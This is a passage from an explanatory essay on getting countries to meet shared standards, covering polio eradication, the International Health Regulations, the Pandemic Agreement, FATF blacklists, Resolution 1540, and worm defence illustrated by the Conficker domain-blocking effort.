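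The campaign tried this in 2016 with one of the three types of poliovirus. Type 2 had last appeared in the wild in 1999, and its vaccine strain caused most of the vaccine-derived outbreaks. Over two weeks in April and May, 155 countries and territories switched from an oral vaccine against all three types to one against only types 1 and 3.

The switch was well coordinated, and almost every country kept to the schedule. But type 2 vaccine virus was still circulating in places where immunity was low, and manufacturers could not supply enough of the inactivated vaccine meant to protect children afterward. As more children were born without protection, outbreaks multiplied. Health workers had to bring back the live type 2 vaccine to stop them, which started new outbreaks where too few children were vaccinated. Type 2 outbreaks had paralyzed more than 3,000 children by 2024, mostly in Africa,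 and an evaluation commissioned by the campaign judged the switch a failure.

In this case, countries failed because they promised to stop using a vaccine on a certain date, when success depended on immunity in the least protected districts. The date was easy to check, and the failure did not come from a country breaking its promise. A better agreement would have made the date conditional on that immunity and on secure supplies of vaccine. Waiting would also have done harm, since each year of delay meant another year of using the vaccine that was causing outbreaks. A redesigned type 2 vaccine, in use since 2021, is much less likely to become dangerous, though it has still started some outbreaks where coverage was low.

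### Where polio stands in late 2026

Wild polio is still endemic in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Afghanistan had 42 cases in 2026 by late October, twice as many as in all of 2025 (Xinhua, *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases*, 2026). Afghan health officials attribute the rise to large numbers of refugees returning from Pakistan. Pakistan confirmed its eleventh case of the year around 1 December (Herriman, *Pakistan reports 11th polio case of 2026*, 2026).

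If the Afghan officials are right, Afghanistan is in a similar position to Bangladesh in 1972, with returning refugees bringing infection to a population that is not well enough protected. But Afghanistan's own policy also matters. Since 2024 the Taliban authorities have restricted house-to-house vaccination, so in many areas families have to bring their children to a mosque or another fixed site, and vaccinators miss more children.

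The virus occasionally travels much farther. A strain from Pakistan paralyzed nine children in Malawi and Mozambique in 2021 and 2022, after Africa had been declared free of wild polio. In 2025, scientists in Germany found wild virus related to Afghan strains in Hamburg's sewage, but nobody there became ill. High vaccination rates protected people in Hamburg, as they had in Europe during the Nigerian boycott.

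Vaccine-derived outbreaks affect more countries than wild polio does. In May 2026, ministers at a meeting on the Horn of Africa and Yemen discussed persistent risks from people moving across borders, according to *Closing the final gaps* (2026) by the Global Polio Eradication Initiative, the partnership of the WHO, Rotary International and others that runs the campaign. In August, the WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Five African countries end polio outbreaks* (2026) announced that five countries had stopped the virus.

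The polio campaign now aims to stop endemic wild polio in 2026 and type 2 vaccine-derived outbreaks by 2028, according to WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). (The committee meets under the International Health Regulations, a treaty on the spread of disease.) New wild cases are still appearing in both endemic countries this autumn, so the campaign will almost certainly miss the first target. Certification has normally required about three years without a detection, so certifying wild polio eradication in 2027, as planned, also looks unachievable.

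The polio campaign also has less money. Its budget fell from $1.1 billion in 2025 to $786 million in 2026, according to Devex's *Global polio coalition braces for 30% budget cut*, which put the funding gap for the 2022–2029 strategy at $1.7 billion. In December 2025 donors meeting in Abu Dhabi pledged $1.9 billion, as Rotary Belux's *Polio vaccination campaign* reports. This may not close the gap, even though it is the larger sum, because such pledges can include money that planners have already counted. Five months later Razia Pendse, a senior WHO official, still listed financing among the campaign's problems, along with missed children, insecurity and a lack of political will, and told the World Health Assembly that "none of these gaps are scientific or technical."

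That judgment is a little too simple, because polio also poses two technical problems. The vaccine can start outbreaks, and infections that cause no symptoms are hard to find. But the judgment is fair for the wild virus in Afghanistan and Pakistan, since the same vaccines have eliminated it almost everywhere else.

In 2025 the polio campaign vaccinated more than 350 million children, of whom only about 55 million lived in Pakistan and Afghanistan, the two countries where polio is still endemic. The rest lived in countries where vaccination had to keep imported wild virus from spreading and stop vaccine-derived outbreaks. A budget cut could weaken vaccination in both groups of countries, and an outbreak in any country would take money away from the others.

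### Is it still worth finishing?

A series of papers in *Science* in 2006 questioned whether polio eradication was feasible and argued that the money would do more good in general immunization programs. *Some lessons for malaria from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative* recounts that critics wanted to merge the campaign into ordinary vaccination services once cases fell to 500 or fewer a year. They also complained that poor countries had to divert staff and effort from other health work to use the donors' money.

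*The economics of malaria control and elimination* calculated, in a year with 27 known wild polio cases, that finishing polio eradication would cost about $18 million for each case averted. This figure greatly overstates the cost of preventing a case, because it compares the spending with only the few cases that occur while the campaign is running. If vaccination lapsed, there could be many thousands, as happened with malaria in Sri Lanka when control lapsed there.

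Barrett argues that keeping a disease at a very low level forever cannot be the best policy if eradication is possible, because a little more effort would permanently end the cost of vaccination. After the debate of 2006, the research group Kid Risk concluded from its models that eradicating polio was better than continued control with the oral vaccine, provided that eradication was feasible within a reasonable time (*Review of poliovirus modeling performed from 2000 to 2019*). That condition looks more doubtful now than it did twenty years ago.

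Money already spent should not affect whether the polio campaign continues. Barrett cites an estimate that the world would save $1.5 billion a year by stopping polio vaccination. At 3 percent interest, those savings are worth $50 billion. If finishing took five more years at about $1 billion a year, the savings alone would justify the attempt with a roughly one in ten chance of success. But many countries expect to keep using the inactivated vaccine as a precaution for years after the last case, and some may never stop. If the world saved only a fifth of the estimated amount, the campaign would need about an even chance of success to pay for itself, not counting the children spared from paralysis.

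## How have countries been held to a minimum standard?

Foreign vaccinators can run a campaign in a country with a weak health service, but outsiders can't write that country's laws, watch its hospitals for new diseases or guard its laboratories year after year. They have to get its government to do that work. Governments have tried four ways to do this: requiring countries to report outbreaks and build up health services, trading vaccines for pathogen samples, blacklisting countries with weak controls on money laundering, and issuing a binding order through the UN Security Council.

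The blacklist has the best record of changing laws, because banks avoid listed countries to protect themselves. It works on governments that are able to comply but unwilling. Governments that lack money or trained staff need help instead, and a listing can leave them poorer. Hidden outbreaks remain the hardest problem, since a government that reports one often loses more than it gains.

### The bargain behind reporting

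In 1851 twelve governments sent delegates to Paris for the first International Sanitary Conference. At the time, each port set its own quarantine against cholera, plague and yellow fever, and a ship could wait for weeks. The delegates drafted common rules, but hardly any government ratified them, partly because doctors still disagreed about whether cholera passed from person to person. No convention took effect until the seventh conference, in Venice in 1892.

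The next convention, signed in Dresden in 1893, set out a bargain that has shaped these rules ever since. Governments promised to tell each other about cholera outbreaks, and in return they agreed to limit the quarantine and other restrictions they could impose on the ships and goods of a country that reported one.

A simple example shows why the maximum matters. Suppose reporting an outbreak costs a country 10 in lost trade and tourism and brings foreign help worth 1, for a net cost of 9. Hiding it lets the outbreak grow, which costs 1. If other countries find out, they impose the same restrictions and also trust the government less, which costs another 12 in total. With d as the chance of discovery, reporting is cheaper when

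9 < 1 + 12d

or when d is above two thirds. If a treaty held the losses of a country that reports to 6, a one-third chance of discovery would be enough. Raising the value of foreign help from 1 to 5 would have the same effect.

### Duties to report and to build

The WHO took over the sanitary conventions after the Second World War and rewrote them as the International Health Regulations. The current version dates from 2005, two years after the SARS epidemic, which China had at first concealed. It binds 196 countries, including every WHO member, because WHO regulations apply to all members except those that opt out by a deadline.

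A government must now notify the WHO within 24 hours of concluding that an event could become an international emergency. The WHO can also act on unofficial reports, such as news stories, and ask the government to confirm them. These rules raise the chance of discovery in the example above, but they do not give the WHO a right to send in inspectors. When the WHO asked China on 1 January 2020 about a cluster of pneumonia in Wuhan, China replied two days later, although the Regulations allow 24 hours for a first answer.

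The 2005 version also gave every country until June 2012 to build "core capacities", meaning the laboratories, trained staff and surveillance needed to detect and respond to an outbreak. By the deadline, 42 of 193 countries said they had met the requirement, 118 had obtained a two-year extension, and 33 had done neither. By 2015, still only 64 of 196 said they complied. Another 81 had asked for an extension, and 48 had neither asked for one nor explained their plans.

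Countries faced very little penalty for missing the deadline. In the Americas, 29 of 35 countries received the first extension. To request a second, a government had to write to the WHO's director-general at least four months ahead and explain the exceptional circumstances that had delayed it, according to PAHO.

Many governments had warned that they could not comply. People's Health Movement's *6.7 Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* recounts that Burundi called the deadline impossible for the WHO's African region and India asked for more time. The Regulations required countries to build the capacities from their existing structures and resources, and poor countries had few of either. Some foreign help came later. Legge (2025) describes US funding for health security work in 30 countries around 2014.

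Ebola spread in Guinea for about three months before anyone identified it in March 2014, and the epidemic killed more than 11,000 people, nearly all of them in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. Médecins Sans Frontières, whose doctors treated many of the patients, told the WHO's board in *International Health Regulations* that the epidemic was a clear case of the Regulations failing. Guinea did not know it had Ebola during those three months, so it was not hiding the outbreak, and a penalty would not have given it the laboratory it needed to identify the virus.

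Countries graded themselves until 2016, when the WHO began offering joint external evaluations. In these, foreign and local experts together score a country from 1 to 5 in areas such as laboratory testing and disease surveillance. More than a hundred countries have had one. The scores help donors see what a country lacks. But a government has to invite the evaluators, so one with something to hide can avoid being scored.

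### Did preparedness scores predict COVID-19 outcomes?

In 2019 the Global Health Security Index, a private ranking of 195 countries, put the United States first and the United Kingdom second. Both then suffered far more deaths from COVID-19 than many countries ranked below them.

The largest early test appeared in *The Lancet* in 2022. The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators compared infection and death rates in 177 countries, after adjusting for factors such as age. Neither the index nor the external evaluation scores had a meaningful association with these rates, but trust did. The group estimated that if people everywhere had trusted each other at least as much as Danes do, the world would have had about 40 percent fewer infections. This estimate rests on a correlation, and trusting countries differ from others in many ways, but the lack of association between scores and outcomes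 still cast doubt on the scores.

A later study by Ledesma and colleagues, published in *BMJ Global Health* in 2023, was more favorable to the index. It used excess deaths instead of reported ones, adjusted for age, and found that countries with higher index scores had lower mortality. These adjustments make sense because well-prepared countries tend to have older populations and count their deaths more completely, both of which make them look worse in unadjusted data. Some of the researchers had helped build the index, which is a reason for caution but doesn't invalidate the adjustments. The scores probably measure something useful that poor leadership or distrust can easily cancel.

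Deaths at home are also an odd measure of how well a country meets duties that exist largely for the benefit of other countries. South Africa's laboratories identified the Omicron variant in November 2021, and the government reported it within days. This gave other countries an early warning, but the United Kingdom, the European Union and the United States almost immediately imposed flight bans on South Africa. The Regulations require a scientific justification for restrictions beyond WHO advice, but a country that ignores this rule faces no penalty. The limit on restrictions that made the bargain of 1893 attractive is therefore now mostly voluntary.

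WHO members amended the International Health Regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect for most countries in September 2025. The amendments added a higher level of alarm called a "pandemic emergency", a committee of member states to support compliance, and a mechanism to direct money toward countries that need it. These changes respond to the missed deadlines, but the committee cannot punish anyone and the mechanism has no guaranteed income. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025.

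### Samples for vaccines

The Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO's members adopted in May 2025, is meant to reward countries for quickly sharing samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens they find. In exchange, manufacturers would supply the WHO with some of the vaccines, tests and drugs they made in a pandemic, for distribution according to need. The Lowy Institute's *World Health Assembly adopts historic pandemic agreement* gives the target as 20 percent of these products as they are made, with at least half of that donated and the rest sold at affordable prices.

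Indonesia had shown why such a trade might be necessary. In 2007 it stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the WHO's laboratories, after an Australian company used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesia was unlikely to be able to afford. In 2011 the WHO's members agreed to a trade of this kind, but only for influenza. Manufacturers have since signed contracts promising part of their future pandemic vaccine, and they pay into a preparedness fund. Countries are sharing samples again, but nobody knows whether manufacturers would deliver the promised vaccine, because no influenza pandemic has tested the contracts.

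For other pathogens, the exchange is still a plan. Its rules belong in an annex to the World Health Assembly's *WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2025), which governments adopted before the annex was finished. Under the adopting resolution, the agreement cannot open for signature until the annex is ready. In May 2026 the members gave themselves another year to finish it. Nine rounds of talks had produced no deal by mid-November, although the Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Negotiators plan to meet again in January, February and March, and hope to finish by May 2027.

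Sixty countries would then have to ratify the agreement, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. The WHO's treaty on tobacco needed only 40 ratifications and took effect 21 months after it was adopted. At that pace, the Pandemic Agreement would take effect in early 2029.

The main dispute is over how closely to tie access to samples and data to the sharing of benefits. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes an African proposal under which countries or regions would keep control of samples and data. A manufacturer could use them only after signing a contract with the WHO to share the benefits. The dispute stems from COVID-19, when rich countries bought most of the early vaccine.

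James Love of Knowledge Ecology International, a group that campaigns for access to medicines, doubts that samples give poor countries much bargaining power, because a manufacturer can usually get the same pathogen from somebody else (Love 2026, *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*). Access to a pathogen is close to a best-shot good, since one country that shares freely is enough. If twenty countries have the virus and each independently has a 10 percent chance of sharing it without conditions, the chance that none does is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. The first country to find a virus may have leverage, but only until the virus turns up elsewhere.

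Pakistan, speaking for its region, answered that "availability somewhere" differs from timely, lawful and traceable access. It has a point about the first weeks, when speed matters most. Love proposes instead that governments demand a share of the products when a manufacturer applies to sell them, regardless of what samples it used. Regulators can already keep a product off the market, and product security laws for software rely on the same power. Love's approach would give a government with a large market much more leverage than a government with a sample, but it would depend on rich countries using that leverage to benefit others.

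Even a finished exchange would meet only part of the need. If factories made enough vaccine in a year for half the world, the WHO's 20 percent share would protect a tenth of the world's people. That would cover health workers and many old people in poor countries, but fall far short of critical coverage for a disease like polio. The agreement's other duties are loose. For example, countries must promote research "within means and resources at their disposal", and many other articles have similar qualifiers.

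### What the American withdrawal changed

The United States left the WHO in January 2026, a year after President Trump ordered the withdrawal and pulled American negotiators out of the pandemic talks. American companies could still sign contracts under the annex, because the promise to supply vaccine would come from the manufacturer. But a government outside the agreement would have no duty to let the doses leave the country, and in a pandemic it might order companies to supply its own population first.

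The WHO has cut its basic budget for 2026 and 2027 by 21 percent, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and merged 76 headquarters departments into 34, according to *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (林, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese site Newtalk. These cuts reduce the help weak countries can expect and the WHO's ability to follow up on rumors of an outbreak.

Other members have replaced some of the money. In May 2025 they agreed to raise their compulsory dues by 20 percent. China now pays the largest dues of any member, but its voluntary gifts were still small in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). In the smallpox campaign, too, compulsory dues were easier to collect than gifts. But a country can stop owing dues by leaving, as the United States did.

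### A list that banks enforce

Banks do much of the enforcement against weak controls on money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, writes the standards, and experts from other countries review how well each country meets them. Caparrós and Finus call money-laundering measures a prime example of a weakest-link good. A criminal can choose where to put dirty money into the banking system, and will look for the country with the weakest checks. The comparison with a virus is imperfect, because other countries can refuse payments from a country with weak controls, but closing their borders to a country with an outbreak doesn't end the disease there.

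The FATF publishes two lists. The gray list is for countries that have serious gaps in their controls but have agreed to a plan for fixing them, and it carries no official sanction. The blacklist is for countries that do not cooperate, and the FATF can ask its members to take countermeasures against them.

A listing can still be expensive. A bank in a small country usually reaches the dollar system through an account at a bigger foreign bank, called a correspondent. Suppose a New York bank earns $200,000 a year from such an account. After the FATF lists the country, the New York bank has to spend $150,000 a year on extra checks. Its yearly chance of missing a criminal payment and being fined $20 million also rises by half a percentage point, which adds $100,000 to its expected annual costs. The bank now expects to lose $50,000 a year on the account, so it closes the account.

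The New York bank saves money by cutting off its client, so it doesn't need to care about money laundering or agree with other banks on a punishment. Travel restrictions, by contrast, also hurt the country that imposes them.

The FATF's lists have had a fairly clear effect on laws. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) found that listed countries were quicker to make terrorist financing a crime. *The impact of grey listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)* (U4 Helpdesk, 2023), a briefing for anti-corruption workers, also credits the gray list with successful reforms. South Africa rewrote several laws at once in December 2022 to try to avoid being listed. The FATF listed it anyway two months later, and South Africa worked through a 22-point plan before leaving the list in October 2025.

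Economists disagree about how much money listed countries lose. Morse found that bank inflows fell by around 15 percent, but the calculation included only ten listed countries because data on the others was incomplete. *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2020) covered all 47 countries listed in the same period, and the effect disappeared. Including them all meant leaving out the other economic factors that Morse had allowed for. That omission made little difference among the original ten, so the choice of countries probably explains most of the difference between the two results.

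Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, studied 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and estimated that gray-listing reduced total capital inflows by 7.6 percent of GDP. But countries may be listed when they are already in trouble, which would itself scare investors away. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, try to address this by also looking for a sudden drop around the day the FATF publishes its decision, and find one of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points of quarterly GDP. Their estimates for the surrounding months range from 1.3 to 2.6 percent, between a sixth and a third of the earlier figure.

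Payment records also support this. Kida and Paetzold cite a study of SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment instructions, in which listed countries received 7 to 10 percent fewer payments from abroad but sent about as many as before. We would expect this pattern if foreign banks were doing the enforcing. On balance, a listing probably reduces inflows by an amount closer to the 2026 estimates. For an economy that produces $100 billion a quarter, those estimates imply a loss of $1.3 billion to $2.6 billion a quarter.

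### Compliance on paper, and who pays

Foreign reviewers can easily see that a country has passed a law, but it is much harder for them to judge whether police and banks use it, so governments have a reason to pass laws and stop there. Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, whom Lagarda and Verastegui cite, argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance that still do economic damage. Lagarda and Verastegui say that their own results concern pressure on countries and don't show any fall in money laundering. The FATF seems to accept part of the criticism, since its latest round of reviews, which began in late 2025, puts more weight on whether controls work in practice.

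Some of the missing money may also have moved to informal channels. Kida and Paetzold found a slight rise in unexplained items in listed countries' accounts, which can be a sign of informal transfers, but the rise was too small to account for most of the fall in inflows. Money is harder to trace in informal channels than in banks, so even a modest shift works against the purpose of the list.

Poorer countries bear most of the cost of gray-listing. In February 2021 the list included nineteen jurisdictions, among them Albania and Zimbabwe, but no member of the G7. Lagarda and Verastegui find that the loss of inflows is concentrated in emerging and developing economies. Only 40 to 70 percent of the loss is reversed when a country comes off the list, perhaps because banks are slow to reopen accounts they have closed. Where a government lacks trained investigators, listing takes resources away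 from a weak defender, whereas weakest-link theory recommends transferring resources to it.

The list puts little pressure on countries with few ties to foreign banks. Iran and North Korea have spent well over a decade on the blacklist, under countermeasures for most of that time, without meeting the FATF's standards. Both are also under heavy sanctions for other reasons, so a listing does less additional harm.

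### An order from the Security Council

The UN Security Council can impose obligations on every UN member without needing each to ratify them. It did so in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, soon after the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan admitted to selling nuclear technology abroad. The resolution requires every state to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of terrorists and other non-state actors. States must also account for, secure and control the export of materials used to make these weapons.

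A committee of the Council's fifteen members, with a small group of experts, tracks what states have done. The Council asked for a first report within six months, but most states missed the deadline. The number of states that had reported was 155 by 2008, 176 in 2016 and about 185 of 193 in 2022, when the Council extended the committee's mandate to 2032. More governments described their laws, and did so faster, than under any voluntary treaty in this field.

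The value of the reports is less certain. The committee records whether a state has a law on each point, relying mostly on the state's own submissions and published legislation. It does not inspect laboratories or investigate violations, and a state that reports nothing faces no automatic penalty. The Council could impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members could veto them. The resolution also lets each state decide what counts as "appropriate effective" controls, so two governments with very different standards can both claim to comply.

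Biological materials are the weakest part of this system. International inspectors visit nuclear and chemical plants under other treaties, and their findings provide evidence to support a government's report, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Resolution 1540 is aimed at theft and misuse, so a government could comply with it and still have laboratories where an accidental release is likely.

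When states can't comply, the committee passes their requests for help to governments and organizations that have offered assistance, but it has no money of its own for this. A small island state may therefore have to meet the Council's requirement for export controls on equipment it neither makes nor ships, with nobody obliged to help it write them.

### Which failure each device can fix

| Device | Who checks | Cost of failing | Best evidence that it works |
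|---|---|---|---|
| Health Regulations: reporting | WHO, partly from unofficial reports | Reputation | Early warning of Omicron |
| Health Regulations: capacities | The country itself, or experts it invites | None | 42 countries claimed to comply in 2012, 64 in 2015 |
| Pandemic Agreement | Not yet settled | Not yet settled | Only the untested influenza contracts |
| FATF lists | Experts from other countries | Loss of foreign money | Faster changes in law |
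| Resolution 1540 | Security Council committee, on paper | None automatic | About 185 countries have reported |

Countries that lack the means need help, as Guinea did in 2014, when the capacity duties set it a deadline but provided no support. An outside evaluation is useful to such countries if funding follows, because donors then know what to pay for. The 2024 amendments connect evaluation to funding, at least on paper. Requests for assistance under Resolution 1540 do the same on a smaller scale, and they also rely on someone volunteering to help.

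Blacklisting works well when countries are unwilling to meet a standard, and the reasons it works suggest when others could copy it. Banks already faced fines for handling dirty money, so the FATF only had to tell them which countries were risky. No airline or investor faces a fine for dealing with a country whose laboratories are careless, so nobody would initially enforce a blacklist of such countries. Governments would first have to create the liability, for instance by making research funders or insurers answerable for the laboratories they support. Blacklisting also works better when a reviewer can check compliance from outside, and it is easier to write a standard that allows this for banking law than for the daily habits of a laboratory.

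Concealment requires a different remedy. The FATF can list a country for refusing to cooperate with reviewers, so a government gains little by keeping them out. Health evaluations, by contrast, are voluntary, and a country that reports an outbreak can face the same flight bans as one caught hiding it. The smallpox campaign addressed this by sending outside commissions to verify each country's claim to be free of the disease, at a time when countries valued certification. Sewage testing and airport sampling can now make a hidden outbreak more likely to be discovered, even without the government's consent, at least once its travelers go abroad. But whether a government reports also depends on how much it would lose by reporting first, and governments have known how to limit that loss since 1893.

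These remedies can conflict. If donors pay only countries with low scores, governments have a reason to look weak, while a blacklist that punishes low scores encourages them to hide the gaps evaluators need to find. Offering help first and penalizing only governments that refuse it or hide an outbreak would reduce the conflict. The gray list partly follows this order by giving a country a plan and time to carry it out, but banks start penalizing the country before it has failed to do so.

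## Is defense against computer worms a weakest-link good?

Defense against computer worms is a weakest-link good when one infected machine can reach all the others on a network, or when the job requires complete coverage, such as blocking every address where a worm might look for instructions. The term fits the internet as a whole poorly, because a machine patched against a flaw is safe from a worm that depends on that flaw, however many infected machines surround it. Most vulnerable machines also run software from a few suppliers, who can improve the protection of millions of them at once.

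### Who does the work

The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied Hirshleifer's three rules to computer systems. In Varian's model, each party i values a working system at vᵢ and pays cᵢ per unit of effort, so its payoff is

P(F)vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

where xᵢ is its own effort, F is the total, lowest or highest effort depending on the rule, and P is the chance that the system works.

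Suppose the system's reliability is P = 1 − e^(−F), where F is effort, so that each further unit of effort adds less than the one before. If only party i's effort counted, it would choose a reliability of 1 − cᵢ/vᵢ, where cᵢ is its cost per unit of effort and vᵢ is the value it places on the system. For three firms that each value the system at 10 and pay 1, 2 and 5 per unit of effort, these levels are 90, 80 and 50 percent.

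Under the total-effort rule, the firm with the lowest cost makes all the effort. It raises reliability to 90 percent, which is more than the other two would pay for, so they make none. Varian expects the same under the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule, all three firms have to make the same effort, and reliability can't rise above the 50 percent that the highest-cost firm would choose. The table shows what happens when a fourth firm joins.

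| Fourth firm's cost per unit | Total effort or best shot | Weakest link, at best |
|---|---|---|
| No fourth firm | 90% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 50% |
| 8 | 90% | 20% |

A new firm can only help under the first two rules and can only hurt under the third. Varian concludes that systems become more reliable as they grow if efforts add up, but less reliable if reliability depends on the weakest link. In theory, adding firms to a weakest-link system makes no difference if all the firms are identical, although van Huyck's experiments suggest that large groups do worse in practice.

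The three original firms would do best as a group at a reliability of about 73 percent, well above 50. Varian proposes a legal standard of due care, under which any firm that fell short pays the others' losses if the system fails. With the standard at 73 percent, the highest-cost firm would prefer to stay at 50, but it complies because staying there would make it owe the other two an average of 10. Compensating every victim regardless of who took care would work badly, because a firm sure of full compensation has no reason to protect itself, and a weakest-link system needs every firm to do so.

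### Protection or backups

A firm that doubts its neighbors' defenses can also prepare for a successful attack. *Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) models players who can invest in protection, such as a firewall, which makes an attack less likely to succeed, and in self-insurance, such as backups, which reduces the damage. Protection also benefits the rest of the network, while backups help only their owner.

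Suppose attacks would cost each firm an average of 100 a year if nobody took precautions. Full protection costs each firm 20 and prevents all attacks if every firm buys it. Full backups cost 40 and remove a firm's loss whatever the others do. If the least protected firm buys only half of full protection, matching it costs 10 and still leaves 50 in losses, so backups are cheaper. When the lowest level of protection is below the break-even point of 75 percent, every firm abandons protection and pays 40 for backups, twice the cost of full protection.

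Doubt about whether other firms will protect themselves can have the same effect. If each of the other firms has a 1 percent chance of neglecting protection entirely, full protection is cheaper than backups in a network with 22 other firms but not in one with 23. Grossklags and colleagues conclude that in a large network, the slightest rumor that one firm will defect is enough to make everyone switch to backups.

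They also propose a "weakest-target" game, meant to cover very aggressive worms, in which the attacker hits only the least protected player. Each player then tries to stay just ahead of the worst, and together they usually spend more than is best for the group. This game describes a burglar choosing one house better than it describes a worm, because a worm that tries addresses at random infects every machine that has the flaw. Being slightly better protected than the worst player helps only if it means having the patch.

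### Writing a patch and installing it

Writing a patch is close to a best-shot good. The project that maintains PHP, the programming language behind most websites, can fix a flaw for all of them with one patch. Installing the patch is closer to a summation good, because someone has to do it on every server. Suppose 10 million machines are vulnerable to a worm that sends ten probes a second to random addresses among the internet's roughly 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses. An infected machine finds a new victim about every 43 seconds. If it takes a day to clean up, it infects about 2,000 others, so R0 is about 2,000, compared with about 6 for polio.

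Critical coverage would then be 99.95 percent, which is hardly achievable. With 90 percent of the machines patched, R is still about 200, and the worm soon infects nearly all of the remaining million. But without any patching it would have infected about 10 million, and at first it spreads only a tenth as fast. Patching thus gives unpatched machines very little herd immunity, but each patch prevents one infection, whatever country the machine is in.

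The time between a patch's release and its installation matters more as attackers get faster. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti 2026), a report from the research center GovAI, cites data from 2008 to 2014 in which half of users took around 100 days to install a patch. Halstead and Righetti think 90 percent of users of widely used software now install patches within two weeks to three months. But a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. In one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos model wrote demonstration exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed Windows flaws, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release.

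Inside an organization, the weakest link can matter a great deal. If a company has 1,000 machines and each is 99.9 percent likely to have the patch, the chance that all of them do is only 37 percent. Many companies rely on a firewall around the whole network and are slower to patch the machines behind it. Johnson (2011), in *Security Games with Market Insurance*, points out that a single breach of this perimeter may let an attacker exploit every machine inside. Some worms also collect passwords from an infected machine and use them to log in to patched ones.

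These networks don't follow national borders. A worm can spread from a company's branch office in a poorly defended country to the company's headquarters without infecting the business next door to the headquarters. For worms, "weakest link" therefore usually describes a machine in a network better than it describes a country.

### How registries blocked Conficker

The Conficker worm is the main example of a threat that required countries to act together. It appeared in November 2008 and spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched four weeks earlier. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, cites a security firm's estimate that about 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. The first version of the worm mainly targeted other machines on the same internal network, and the second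 could also spread by USB stick.

Each day, computers infected with Conficker used the date to calculate a list of 250 domain names and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's author could calculate the same list, register one of the names and put new code there. Security researchers who had reverse-engineered the worm could also calculate the list and register the names first, but they had to block every name because the author needed only one.

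A small company, Support Intelligence, began registering 500 domain names a day to cover the first two versions of Conficker. This would have cost thousands of dollars a day indefinitely, and CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and Industry Response* (2009) says the approach quickly became unworkable. In February 2009 the company's researchers and others met in Atlanta with ICANN, the organization that coordinates domain names. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) reports that the registries that run .com and .org, along with several others, agreed to block the names themselves.

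The worm's author responded with a version that would generate 50,000 domain names a day from April 1, across about 110 registries, most of them national ones such as Canada's .ca. The defenders, by then called the Conficker Working Group, had less than three weeks to bring in more than 100 countries. Few of the national registries were ready. Ritchie (2009), from the Canadian registry, wrote that they had lacked, among other things, any way to block names, policies for doing so and an established channel for contacting one another. Most had no formal relationship with ICANN, and SecurityWeek reported that local laws sometimes got in the way. Some registries refused to block anything without a court order.

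One missing registry mattered far more than one missed domain name because each infected machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 names a day, according to an analysis by the research institute SRI International. If the defenders missed one name, the worm's author could reach about 1 percent of the machines that day. But a registry that refused to help would leave about 455 names open, if the names were spread evenly across registries. By registering all of them, the worm's author could reach about 99 percent of the machines in a day. Zeigast, an engineer who helped run the blocking, concluded in the slides *Conficker Sinkhole* that anything short of complete success was failure. That is nearly true for a missing registry, but it overstates the harm from a single missed name.

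Most registries joined in, and they had their own reason to. Ritchie warned that a registry that did nothing would face repeated abuse of its names. Blocking a few hundred names a day was fairly cheap once a registry had a way to do it. The task was therefore close to the game between identical countries, in which the players need coordination more than payments. Compliance was also easy to check. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) describes how the group sent 110 registry operators monthly lists of names, months in advance, and automatically verified that each name was blocked before the worm was due to use it.

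Nearly everyone the Rendon Group interviewed thought the blocking had kept the author from controlling the machines, but all the interviewees were members of the working group, and the record is more mixed. Almost a million machines had switched to the newer version despite the group's efforts. That version could also pass updates directly from one infected machine to another, without any domain name, so even perfect cooperation among registries would have left a channel open. Halstead and Righetti offer another reason nobody used Conficker for a major attack. In their account, its owners found it too risky to use because it had spread so far and attracted so much attention.

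### The machines nobody cleaned

The working group considered the millions of machines it left infected its biggest failure. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten followed up in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015), using records of infected machines still trying to reach the blocked names. They found nearly a million machines still infected six years on.

Several countries had by then set up national centers to help internet providers and their customers remove malware. Asghari and colleagues compared infections across countries and found that these centers had no visible effect on how fast Conficker disappeared. Technological development and the use of unlicensed software explained much more of the variation between countries. Owners of pirated copies of Windows often couldn't get patches. Clean-up was even slower than the replacement of computers running Windows XP, which suggests many infections ended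 only when somebody threw the machine away.

The result doesn't prove that clean-up centers are useless. Conficker's operators had lost contact with it, so some providers may have sensibly spent their time on more dangerous malware. But Asghari and colleagues found machines infected with both Conficker and GameOver Zeus, a program criminals used to steal banking details. This suggests that nobody was reaching the owners of machines with old infections. Some governments have since tried removing malware remotely, without waiting for the owners to act.

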